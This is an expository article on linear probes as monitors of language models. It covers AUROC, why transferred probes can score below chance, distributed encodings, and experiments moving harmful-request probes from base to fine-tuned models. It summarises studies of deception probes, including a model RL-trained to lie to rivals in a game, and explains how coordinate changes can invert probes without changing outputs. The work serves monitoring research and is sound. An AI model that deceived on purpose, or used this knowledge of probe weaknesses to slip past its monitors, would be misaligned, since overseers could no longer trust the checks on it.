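# What below-chance probe transfer and distributed encodings show about representation change after fine-tuning

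## Probes, transfer and distributed encodings

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity carries a given piece of information, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Probes take very little compute to run, and Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, describe them as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time. Researchers also use probes to compare models. If a probe works on one version of a model but fails on the next, they might naturally suspect that the training in between changed the model internally.

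Two findings are especially likely to look like evidence that fine-tuning (further training after a model's first, general training) changed how a network represents something. The first is that a probe carried over to the fine-tuned model sometimes ranks examples the wrong way round, so that false statements score as truer than true ones. The second is that sometimes no small group of neurons carries the information, because thousands of them each carry a little. Whether either finding is evidence of such a change depends on details of how probes work.

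### Activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through several dozen layers of computation. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. This vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, and 5,120 in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Most probes read the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. A single number in an activation is a unit. Many papers call any unit a neuron, though strictly the neurons are the units in the feed-forward part of each layer (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), where the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

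Positions matter because attention lets the activation at a position draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and the model generates its answer from the last position after the final layer. Suppose a prompt gives a news article and then a question about it. As Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, information from the article must pass through the later positions, those of the question and the answer cue, before it can affect the reply. So a probe on the article's positions and a probe on the last position measure different stages of the computation, and one can succeed where the other fails.

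### Fitting and scoring a probe

To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, picks a layer and a position (often the last token, or an average over the last few), records the activation x for each example, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b. The probe's score for an example is w · x + b.

There are two common ways to choose the weights. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and searches for the w and b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference-of-means method computes w directly as the vector from one class's average activation to the other's, called the concept direction. The boundary is then the midpoint between the two class means projected onto that direction. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested this version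 against logistic regression. The two methods can give different directions from the same data, because logistic regression can put less weight on units that vary a lot within each class.

With either method, the score changes only when the activations move along w. In a toy network with two units and a probe with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the activations (3, 1) and (4, 3) both score 5. An update that moved the network from the first to the second would change its internal state but not the probe's output. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, makes the same point for models with thousands of units, where activations can move in thousands of directions without affecting the score.

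The number of labelled examples also matters. Wu and Wei trained probes on all layers of the Qwen2.5 models to tell true factual statements from false ones, using between 32 and a million labels. Probes on the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to their best performance, while probes on the largest, with 72 billion, needed about 240. A probe that scores near chance on a small model may therefore have had too few examples.

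Papers mainly report performance as accuracy or AUROC (some papers write AUC). Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores would give 0.5.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it can stay nearly constant after a model update even when the error rate at a fixed threshold changes a lot. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold at which a probe for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the underlying model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 across all 18. The update had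 shifted the scores and left their order nearly intact. AUROC is therefore the better starting point for questions about representation, because the extra errors at the old threshold had little to do with whether the model still separated the classes.

Even a high AUROC shows only that the information is available in the activations, not how much it shapes them. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) report that a probe on the speech model wav2vec2 recovered the speaker's identity with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two numbers are not on the same scale, so they don't show that the speaker matters more to the model. A probe may also detect a correlated property instead of the intended one. For example, many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe for part of speech may work by identifying the word.

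### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of transfer

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, and fine-tuning is any further training of that model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses, while preference optimization trains it to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which can be used with any of these methods, the original weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a compact correction to them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train such an adapter in a small game that rewarded a model with +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for telling a rival a falsehood. One of the resulting models, built on Gemma-2-9B, answered falsely on every rival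 trial in the test.

Different kinds of fine-tuning change a model by very different amounts, so a claim about "fine-tuning" should name the kind. Tsatsos compared activations before and after training, prompt by prompt, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples curated with a stronger reasoning model lowered the cosine to between 0.79 and 0.96. For the available models trained with reinforcement learning alone, it stayed at 0.9998 or above, so Tsatsos dropped them from the study. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed four public checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2-7B, and also found the largest change at the supervised stage, where probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 before levelling off. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning is harmless to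 representations in general, and Jayabahu's game shows how completely it can change behaviour.

A transferred probe is one that a researcher fits in one setting and applies unchanged in another. Researchers usually compare it with an own probe, which they fit afresh in the new setting to estimate what a linear classifier could have found there. Papers use "transfer" for two different experiments.

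Two studies found that a probe can score well below chance on new data even when the model's weights have not changed since the probe was trained. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a prompt had asked the model to be honest or deceptive, then tested it on ten sets of more realistic deception. On one set, drawn from a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie about facts they know, the probe's AUROC was 0.374, where chance is 0.5. Probes trained on each set itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Rewording the original probe's training prompts raised its score on the difficult set to 0.697, although the researchers chose that wording after seeing the results. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report an even lower score, about 0.28, for a probe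 trained on answers given under an instruction to be dishonest and tested on ordinary true and false statements.

The other experiment keeps the data the same and changes the model. The researcher fits a probe on a base model and applies it to a fine-tuned descendant, which is possible because both models have the same layers, with the same number of units in each. Tsatsos did this for harmful requests with four base models and two descendants of each. The probes still worked on all eight descendants, with AUROC on the main test set changing by between −0.011 and +0.027.

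Some designs change both the model and the type of answer, which makes the cause of a failure harder to identify. If a probe is trained on a base model's honest answers and tested on a fine-tuned model's deceptive ones, a poor score could come from the new weights or from the new kind of answer. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing probes within the same model, for both base and chat models. They trained the probes on several kinds of true and false statement and tested them on sycophantic answers, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with the user. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model. They conclude that post-training moved sycophancy away from other kinds of untruth. Because they did not test any probe on a different model from the one it was trained on, their comparison measures how well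 the two tasks line up within each model and cannot show whether a base model's probe would still work in the chat model.

### Localized and distributed encodings

The contrast between local and distributed representation comes from connectionist research in the 1980s. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compares a local scheme, which uses one unit for each entity, with a distributed scheme, in which each entity is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Networks tended to develop distributed representations without being designed to. For example, NETtalk, a 1987 system that learned to pronounce English text, distinguished consonants from vowels by two patterns across all its hidden units, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*.

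We can ask where a language model encodes a concept on at least three levels: neurons, directions, and layers and positions. An encoding is localized at the level of neurons if a small set of them carries most of the concept, and distributed if many neurons each carry a small part and no small set carries most of it. A concept may also vary along one direction in activation space or need several, and it may be present in a short stretch of the network or nearly everywhere. The answer on one level does not determine the answers on the others.

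Neurons and directions are the easiest pair to confuse. If a concept direction has length one in a space of 4,096 units and every unit contributes equally, each coordinate is 1/64 and each unit accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared length. Deleting any forty units would remove about 1% of the squared length. This encoding is as distributed over neurons as it could be by any measure of spread, yet it lies on a single direction, and one weighted sum of the units recovers it completely. Rotating the axes so that one ran along that direction would put the whole encoding in a single coordinate.

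Finding a small set of neurons that suffices for prediction does not prove that the information is localized in them. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a probe restricted to 0.01% of all units, about ten of them, could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But probes on random sets of the same size also had some success, which suggests that the signal was available in many places. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a similar result for wrong answers to factual questions. Sparse probes fitted on different question sets selected only partly overlapping neurons, yet each probe also worked on the other sets.

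Being able to predict a property from a set of units also doesn't mean that those units control the model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. Information that many units carry may still affect behaviour through relatively few of them.

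### Two inferences

The first inference is that if a transferred probe inverts, meaning its AUROC is reliably below 0.5, then fine-tuning changed the representation. Jayabahu notes that when a truth probe inverts on a model trained to deceive, the natural reading is that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Suppose a probe for true statements does well on a base model, and a researcher applies it unchanged to three fine-tuned versions, where its AUROC is 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10. In the 0.95 model, a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one 95% of the time, so there is little to explain. In the 0.50 model, the probe does no better than chance. Fine-tuning may have erased the distinction between true and false, or moved it to a direction orthogonal to the probe's direction w, where the probe can't detect it, and the AUROC alone can't distinguish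 these cases.

At an AUROC of 0.10, a false statement outscores a true one 90 times in 100. Reversing the sign of every score raises the AUROC to 0.90 with no new training. If the test set is large enough to rule out luck, this model's activations must still differ between true and false statements along the direction the old probe used. The lowest of the three scores is therefore far more informative than the middle one. It also counts against the simplest account of loss, in which the model has erased the distinction, because that should produce a score near 0.50. A shifted threshold can't explain the result either. As Laubrock observes of a model's own judgments, a general lean towards one answer affects all items alike and cannot reverse their order.

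The score of 0.10 does not show why the order reversed. The representation of truth may have reversed direction, or the probe may have tracked another property all along, one that correlated positively with truth in the training data and negatively in the test data.

The second inference, that a concept has no location because its encoding is spread everywhere, needs a much stronger premise than an encoding spread over neurons. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, works through a strong form of the premise, in which every weight on every unit helps to compute every content. If that were so, only the network as a whole could represent any one thing, and there would be no particular place to look for it. But a concept spread over neurons can still lie on one direction, at one layer, at the last token. Hinton and colleagues had already described their own scheme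 as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale", with distributed patterns inside specialized modules.

To show that fine-tuning changed how widely a concept is spread across units, a study must measure the spread in both the base model and the fine-tuned model. A concept that occupies thousands of units after fine-tuning may have occupied just as many before.

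## How a transferred probe can score below chance

Whether a transferred probe scores below chance depends on its weights and on how the two classes of activations are arranged in the new setting. Because of this geometry, some internal changes to the model can push the probe's AUROC far below 0.5, while others should leave it close to 0.5.

### From class separation to AUROC

The AUROC is the probability that a random positive example's score minus a random negative one's is above zero. Suppose the scores in each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread σ, and the two class means lie d′σ apart. The difference is then Gaussian too, with mean d′σ and spread σ√2, because the variances of two independent quantities add. So

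AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below z. The formula comes from signal detection theory, and Tsatsos also runs it backwards to convert a measured AUROC into a class separation. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.33, 0.50 corresponds to zero, and 0.05 corresponds to −2.33. A negative d′ means that the positive class has the lower mean score.

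The separation itself comes from the activations. Let δ be the vector from the negative class's mean activation to the positive class's (the concept direction, with its length kept), and let Σ be the average of the two classes' covariance matrices, which describes how much the activations vary within a class along each direction. For a probe with score w · x + b, the class means differ by w · δ and the within-class variance of the scores is wᵀΣw, which gives

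d′ = w · δ / √(wᵀΣw).

The offset b shifts every score equally, so it cancels. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, prove that the AUROC formula holds for this d′ as long as the scores in each class are Gaussian, even if the activations are not and the two classes differ in spread. Since the denominator is always positive, the sign of w · δ determines whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, and the spread affects only how far it is from 0.5.

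On real activations, the assumption is roughly right. In the same paper, 73% of the score distributions had a skewness within ±0.5, and 79% had a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) within ±1 of the Gaussian value. But when a distribution has a heavy tail, the class with the higher mean can still rank lower. If 90% of positive examples scored −1, the other 10% scored 20, and every negative example scored 0, the positive class would have the higher mean but an AUROC of 0.10.

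### Turning the concept direction

The simplest case is a pair of round clouds, in which activations vary equally in every direction around their class mean. The best linear probe then points straight along δ, and its separation is the length of δ divided by σ. Now suppose that fine-tuning turns the concept direction by an angle θ and the old probe stays where it was. Projecting the new clouds onto the old direction shrinks the distance between their means by a factor of cos θ and leaves their spread unchanged. The transferred probe therefore has

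d′(transferred) = d′(own) × cos θ.

For a fine-tuned model whose own probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95, this gives:

| Angle θ | cos θ | Transferred d′ | Transferred AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 2.33 | 0.95 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 120° | −0.50 | −1.16 | 0.21 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −2.33 | 0.05 |

A 35° turn removes 18% of the separation available to the probe but lowers its AUROC by only four points. The AUROC drops below 0.5 only once the turn passes 90°, and then it falls quickly, so a very low score doesn't require a turn close to 180°. For example, a truth probe in the study by Ying and colleagues scored about 0.28. Probes trained on the target statements themselves scored above 0.95, so if the clouds were round, the turn would have been between 90° and about 111°.

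The formula compares the old probe with what is available in the new model, which may be more than the base model had. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the old difference between the classes intact and adds a second difference at right angles to it, 0.7 times as long. The concept direction turns by 35°, but the old probe keeps its d′ of 2.33 and its AUROC of 0.95 because the added difference is perpendicular to w and doesn't affect the scores. The own probe's AUROC rises to about 0.98. We therefore can't tell from the angle alone whether training reduced the difference along the old direction or added a new one perpendicular to it.

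### Alignment between contexts

The same geometry applies when the weights stay fixed and only the kind of input changes. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work this out for inputs that have a shape (square or circle) and a colour (red or blue). Let u_red be the vector from the mean activation of red circles to that of red squares, and let u_blue be the same vector for blue shapes. Their alignment α is the cosine of the angle between them. A difference-of-means probe learns shape from red examples only, and then classifies blue ones with its threshold at the midpoint of the two blue classes. If the scores are Gaussian, its error rate is

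error = Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ_blue),

where σ_blue is the within-class spread of the blue scores along the probe. With positive alignment the probe does better than chance, with zero alignment it is wrong half the time, and with negative alignment it does worse than chance. At α = −1 the two shape directions lie on one line but point opposite ways. Because σ_blue is the spread along the probe itself, the blue clouds don't have to be round.

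The quantity α‖u_blue‖/σ_blue is the transferred probe's d′, so the proposition and the AUROC formula describe the same thing on two scales. The table's d′ of −1.16 at 120° corresponds to an AUROC of 0.21 and an error rate of 72%.

Yang and colleagues also give a condition under which the alignment turns negative. They split the mean activations into a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour, and an interaction part that depends on the combination. The interaction part adds to the shape difference among red examples and subtracts from it among blue ones. If the parts are perpendicular to each other, then

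α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν),

where ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part. Alignment is negative whenever the interaction part is the longer of the two. If it is twice as long, ν is 4 and α is −0.6, and a probe with an own-probe benchmark of 0.95 would transfer at about 0.16.

A language model could behave the same way, with truth in place of shape and an honest or dishonest instruction in place of colour. The interaction part would then encode whether a statement complies with the instruction. If that part is longer than the part for truth, a truth probe trained under the honest instruction will invert under the dishonest one, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

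### Why random change predicts chance

Suppose fine-tuning had scrambled the representation so thoroughly that the new concept direction was unrelated to the old one. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, each squared coordinate averages 1/4,096. The squared cosine between two unrelated directions has the same average, so a typical cosine is about ±1/64, or ±0.016.

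If the own-probe AUROC is 0.95, a cosine of that size gives the transferred probe an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51. An AUROC of 0.21 requires a cosine of −0.5, 32 times the typical magnitude. Under this model, random rebuilding will almost never produce a clear inversion.

The main reason to treat an inversion differently from a score near 0.5 is that a probe inverts only when its weights have a systematic negative overlap with the new class difference. Something about the old axis must therefore have survived, though not necessarily the concept itself.

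### Real activations are not round

The prediction of 0.49–0.51 relies on variation being spread evenly over thousands of dimensions. In the 8,192-dimensional activations that Ying and colleagues studied, most of the variation fell within fewer than 100 effective dimensions. As a rough guide, unrelated directions in 100 dimensions with equal variation in each have a typical cosine of 0.1, which widens the predicted range to 0.43–0.57.

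The range of scores from unrelated directions also widens when the classes are very well separated. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte calculated that the largest d′ any linear probe could reach was above 20 on every dataset. They computed these values on the same data they used to fit the reference probes, which probably inflates them. But if d′ really were 20, unrelated directions would typically score anywhere from 0.41 to 0.59, even if activations within each class varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions.

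A few very large coordinates can move a random probe's score further from chance. Suppose one unit varies so much that it dominates almost any probe's score, and that this unit alone would separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.80. A random probe gives the unit a positive weight half the time and a negative weight otherwise, so such probes would score close to 0.80 or 0.20, and hardly ever near 0.50. Their average would still be exactly 0.5, because reversing w turns any AUROC into one minus itself. Expecting each probe to score near 0.5 because its weights are random would therefore greatly underestimate the spread.

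In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) measured how much AUROC can vary across random directions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given biographies with a deliberately altered year and split them into separate claims. Yen compared 108 claims in which the model restored the true year with 62 in which it copied the altered one. At the last layer, the middle 95% of 1,000 random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. A probe transferred from a question-answering dataset scored 0.22 and 0.18 at two earlier layers, both within the range for random directions. Yen suggests that high-variance directions happen to separate such small, structured sets, but did not test this explanation.

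An inversion of 0.18 on data like these is not evidence of surviving structure, because an arbitrary direction could easily have produced it. A below-chance score can be such evidence only if it falls outside the range that random directions reach on the same examples.

### When a small turn is enough

The best linear probe also stops pointing along the concept direction δ when within-class variation is larger in some directions than in others. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance, so it puts less weight on directions with a lot of within-class variation and more on directions with little. Logistic regression does approximately the same.

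A two-unit example shows how a small turn in the concept direction can invert a transferred probe. Let the first unit have a within-class variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. In the base model, the class difference is δ = (10, 2), so the best probe has weights w = (0.1, 2) and an AUROC of 0.94. Fine-tuning changes the class difference to (10, −1). The concept direction has turned by only 17°, but w · δ is now 0.1 × 10 − 2 × 1 = −1, and the transferred probe's AUROC falls to 0.38. A difference-of-means probe, with weights (10, 2), would barely change, going from 0.77 to 0.76. The concept is still readable after fine-tuning, since a fresh probe on the new activations reaches 0.84.

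A transferred probe's predictions can invert even when the concept direction has turned only slightly, if the reversal is confined to a low-variance component that the probe relied on heavily. An inversion therefore does not show that the direction turned by more than 90°.

There is a version of the cosine formula that handles this case. For two probes u and v, define the covariance-weighted cosine as

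cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv).

If the own probe is the best linear one, the transferred d′ equals the own d′ multiplied by this weighted cosine, which reduces to cos θ when the clouds are round. In the example, the ordinary cosine is +0.96 between the two concept directions and −0.99 between the two best probes. The weighted cosine between those probes is −0.32, and only this value gives the correct transferred score. In language models, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that a weighted cosine, using the covariance of both classes pooled together, explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC in all eight of their comparisons, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

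Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, show that real probes transfer less well when they rely on low-variance directions. They moved probes between models from different families by fitting a rotation from one model's activations to the other's on 600 unlabelled sentences. They then varied the probe in steps, from one that corrects fully for the covariance to a plain difference of means. Transfer improved with every step on all four main tasks. On a test of safe and unsafe prompts, difference-of-means probes reached 0.97 after transfer, and logistic regression reached 0.91.

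In a test of truthful answers, the last step towards the difference of means lowered the probe's AUROC on the original model from 0.93 to 0.87, while its AUROC after transfer rose from 0.81 to 0.82. The probe that performs best on the model it was trained on is therefore not always the one that transfers best. If a logistic probe inverts after transfer, a researcher can check whether a difference-of-means probe inverts too. If it doesn't, the cause probably lies in low-variance directions.

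### Changes of coordinates

Some changes to a network alter every activation without altering anything the network does. Suppose the new activations are x′ = Ax + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed shift. This affine change of coordinates loses no information. If the original probe has weights w and offset b, a probe with weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′ · c gives every input the same score as before. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) make it a general principle that a probe has to change along with the coordinates to keep the same scores.

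A refitted probe can make that adjustment. Logistic regression without a penalty gives the same scores after any such change. With the usual penalty on squared weights, it is unaffected by rotations, but stretching some directions more than others can change its solution. The same is true of the difference-of-means method.

A transferred probe can't adjust at all, and how badly it fails depends on the change:

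- A shift, or an equal stretch in all directions, leaves the order of the scores and the AUROC intact, though an old threshold may stop working.
- An uneven stretch or a rotation can change the order, because the old weights now act like the weights Aᵀw on the original activations.
- Reversing the sign of every unit reverses the order completely, so an AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.05.

Transformers allow several of these changes. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes a rotation of the whole residual stream, shared by all layers. If the normalization layers have no learned weights, the surrounding weights can absorb the rotation and the network computes the same function. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) covers a narrower group of changes that reorder the units and flip the signs of some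 or all of them, and proves that the attention weights stay identical. If every sign flipped, a model could give exactly the same answers as before while every linear probe on its residual stream inverted.

An attention head's value vectors, which carry the information that the head copies between positions, can undergo any invertible linear change, including uneven stretches, without changing the head's output if the output weights compensate. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this symmetry. A probe on these vectors therefore depends on a more arbitrary choice of coordinates than a probe on the residual stream.

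Lee and Kondor prove a converse for the final layer. If two models give identical output scores, an invertible affine map connects their final activations, provided that those activations span the whole space and the output matrices have full rank. The theorem does not extend to earlier layers, where the activations of models with the same outputs may differ in ways that no invertible affine map captures.

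The angle between two directions also depends on how the activations are scaled. When Tsatsos compared a base model's concept direction with its distilled successor's in raw units, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, because a few very large coordinates dominated it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave a stable cosine of 0.82. A reported angle therefore means little if the scaling isn't reported too.

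Nothing makes separately trained models share coordinates, so Alpman and Altun had to fit a rotation before they could transfer a probe. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from the base model's coordinates and usually makes limited changes to them. Tsatsos measured rotations of between 17° and 35°, far less than a full reversal. A change of coordinates alone is therefore an unlikely cause of inversion after ordinary fine-tuning, but a likely one when the two models do not descend from the same weights.

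## Moving a probe from a base model to its fine-tuned version

Applying a base model's probe to the fine-tuned version is informative about fine-tuning only if nothing else changed, and researchers need several other scores for comparison.

### Keeping everything but the weights the same

Both models should receive the same tokens. Chat models normally take prompts wrapped in a template that marks who is speaking, while base models take plain text. If only the fine-tuned model gets the template, its activations will differ partly because its input does. Tsatsos gave every model plain text. Shire and Kim did the same in the first half of their study, but gave each chat model its own template in the second half. In three of those later pairs, the input changed along with the weights, and the study does not separate the two effects. Plain text also has a drawback, because it isn't a chat model's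 usual format. Running the experiment twice, once with plain text for both models and once with the same template for both, would address both concerns.

The examples also need the same labels for both models. They always have them when the label describes the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, but they may not when it describes what the model does. Alpman and Altun moved sycophancy probes between models, labelling each prompt by whether the model being tested gave up its own answer to match the user's. The AUROC of logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. For difference-of-means probes, on prompts where the user's view contradicted both models' answers, 98% of the drop came from the two models giving in on different prompts, and very little came from the probe's direction becoming less accurate.

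The probe should read the same layer and token positions in both models, and the researcher should choose them using only the base model's training data. Searching every layer of the fine-tuned model for the most striking score would turn up results that are due to chance, including inversions. Tsatsos chose layers on the base model and tested every layer only afterwards, as a check. The largest loss at any layer was 0.030.

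Many probes standardise each unit before weighting it, so that

score = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ + b,

where mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of unit j over the base model's training prompts. These numbers are part of the probe and should stay fixed along with the weights. Recomputing the means on the fine-tuned model would only shift the scores, but recomputing the standard deviations would change the effective weights, wⱼ/sⱼ. A unit whose spread doubled during fine-tuning would count half as much, and the order of the scores could change. The new values would also depend on the prompts used to compute them. Shire and Kim found re-standardising valid only when the reference prompts had the same mix of classes as the originals.

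### Scores to compare it with

The transferred probe should first be compared with a probe trained on the fine-tuned model, using the same prompts, layer and settings. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, a frozen base-model probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on a coding reward. A probe refitted at each checkpoint also fell, but only to 0.792. The frozen probe's poor fit to the new activations can therefore account for only about half of its drop.

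A probe trained on the fine-tuned model itself (its "own probe") isn't always an upper limit on how accurate a transferred probe can be. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained truth probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's probe was more accurate than the own probe in 8 of 12 comparisons. When the test data differ from the training data, an own probe may learn patterns specific to its training set that don't help on the test set.

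Testing the fine-tuned model's probe on the base model also helps. In the earlier example, where fine-tuning added a second class difference at right angles to the old one, the base probe performed as well on the fine-tuned model as on the base model. With round clouds, the fine-tuned model's probe falls from 0.98 to 0.91 on the base model, because it relies partly on the second difference, which the base model lacks. Du and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry when they copied activations for factual statements from one model into the other. Copying from the base model to the fine-tuned one almost always worked, while copying back often failed. They conclude that training kept the old representations of knowledge and added new ones.

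The reverse run, from the fine-tuned model to the base model, is especially useful for checking an inversion. The class separation of a difference-of-means probe has the same sign as δ_base · δ_tuned, which is the same in both directions. If both runs use the same scaling and only one inverts, the likely cause is sampling error or an unusual score distribution.

Fine-tuning changes activations in many ways at once, so a rotation of the concept direction means little until the researcher has measured how far control directions rotate. Control directions are built the same way but from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How".

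The last comparison is with a classifier trained only on the prompt's text. Fine-tuning can't change this classifier's score, because the text is the same for both models. A probe that mainly detects words that correlate with the label could therefore transfer almost perfectly, and its success would show little about how either model represents the concept.

### Harmful-request probes on eight successors

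Tsatsos follows nearly all of these steps, but transfers probes only from base model to successor. Each base model has two successors, a reasoning model distilled by DeepSeek and the original developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The probes are logistic regressions on activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt.

The training prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests written so that alarming words appear in both classes. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, and its unsafe counterpart asks about killing a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and always tested a probe on a group left out of its training data.

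| Base model (AUROC) | Successor | Transferred probe | Own probe | Angle θ | cos θ | Share of separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 |
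| | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The AUROC barely changed despite the rotations, and the angle did not predict the change. The two 17° rotations came with gains of 0.027 and 0.006, while rotations of more than 30° came with changes between −0.011 and +0.010. Each successor's own probe scored higher than the base model's probe had on the base model, so the successors were, if anything, slightly easier to probe.

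The last column compares the transferred probe's class separation with the own probe's. For round clouds, the share of separation kept should equal cos θ. On the distilled models it was higher than that in all four families, by 6 to 16 percentage points, while on the chat models it was higher for some and lower for others. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, but calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four values. Noise in the own probes may also inflate the share. Each was trained on about 400 prompts for several thousand units, so it may underestimate the best achievable separation.

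Tsatsos built 38 control directions for the distilled models. Thirty-five used labels unrelated to safety, one for each way of dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three labels were whether the prompt began with "How", whether it had a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. In three model families, the safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 group-division directions, and in the fourth it turned slightly less than all of them, with margins of only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction turned further than the safety direction in every family. A turn of 30° to 35° is therefore ordinary for these models and does not show a change in how they represent harm.

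The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728 on XSTest. The base probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20, so they detect more than the wording. Prompt length in characters averaged 0.508 on its own, near chance, but ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the eight groups. Length alone can therefore score far below chance in a group without any language model involved, and a transferred probe that partly tracks length could invert there for the same reason.

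Tsatsos also tested the probes on an independent benchmark, OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The base probes were weaker here, with AUROCs from 0.669 to 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. They transferred just as well, though, with AUROC changes between −0.015 and +0.053. At their default threshold, they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests, so the signal that transferred partly reflects how harmful a request sounds.

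The study covers one concept, one distillation recipe and base models from two developers. The eight folds share most of their training prompts, so the confidence intervals on the XSTest changes are too narrow. Even as reported, the interval for one distilled model extends to a loss of 0.045. The agreement across four families and two test sets is better evidence than any single row of the table.

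### Other concepts and other kinds of fine-tuning

Shire and Kim's comparisons include the chat versions of six base models. They also followed OLMo-2-7B through its training stages, training a harmful-prompt probe at each stage and testing it at the next. The AUROC went from 0.973 to 0.976 across supervised fine-tuning, from 0.9860 to 0.9864 across preference optimization, and stayed at 0.9863 across the final stage. On a different dataset, a probe trained on the base model had an AUROC of 0.917 on that model and 0.921 when applied directly to the finished chat model. These results show no sign of small losses adding up across stages.

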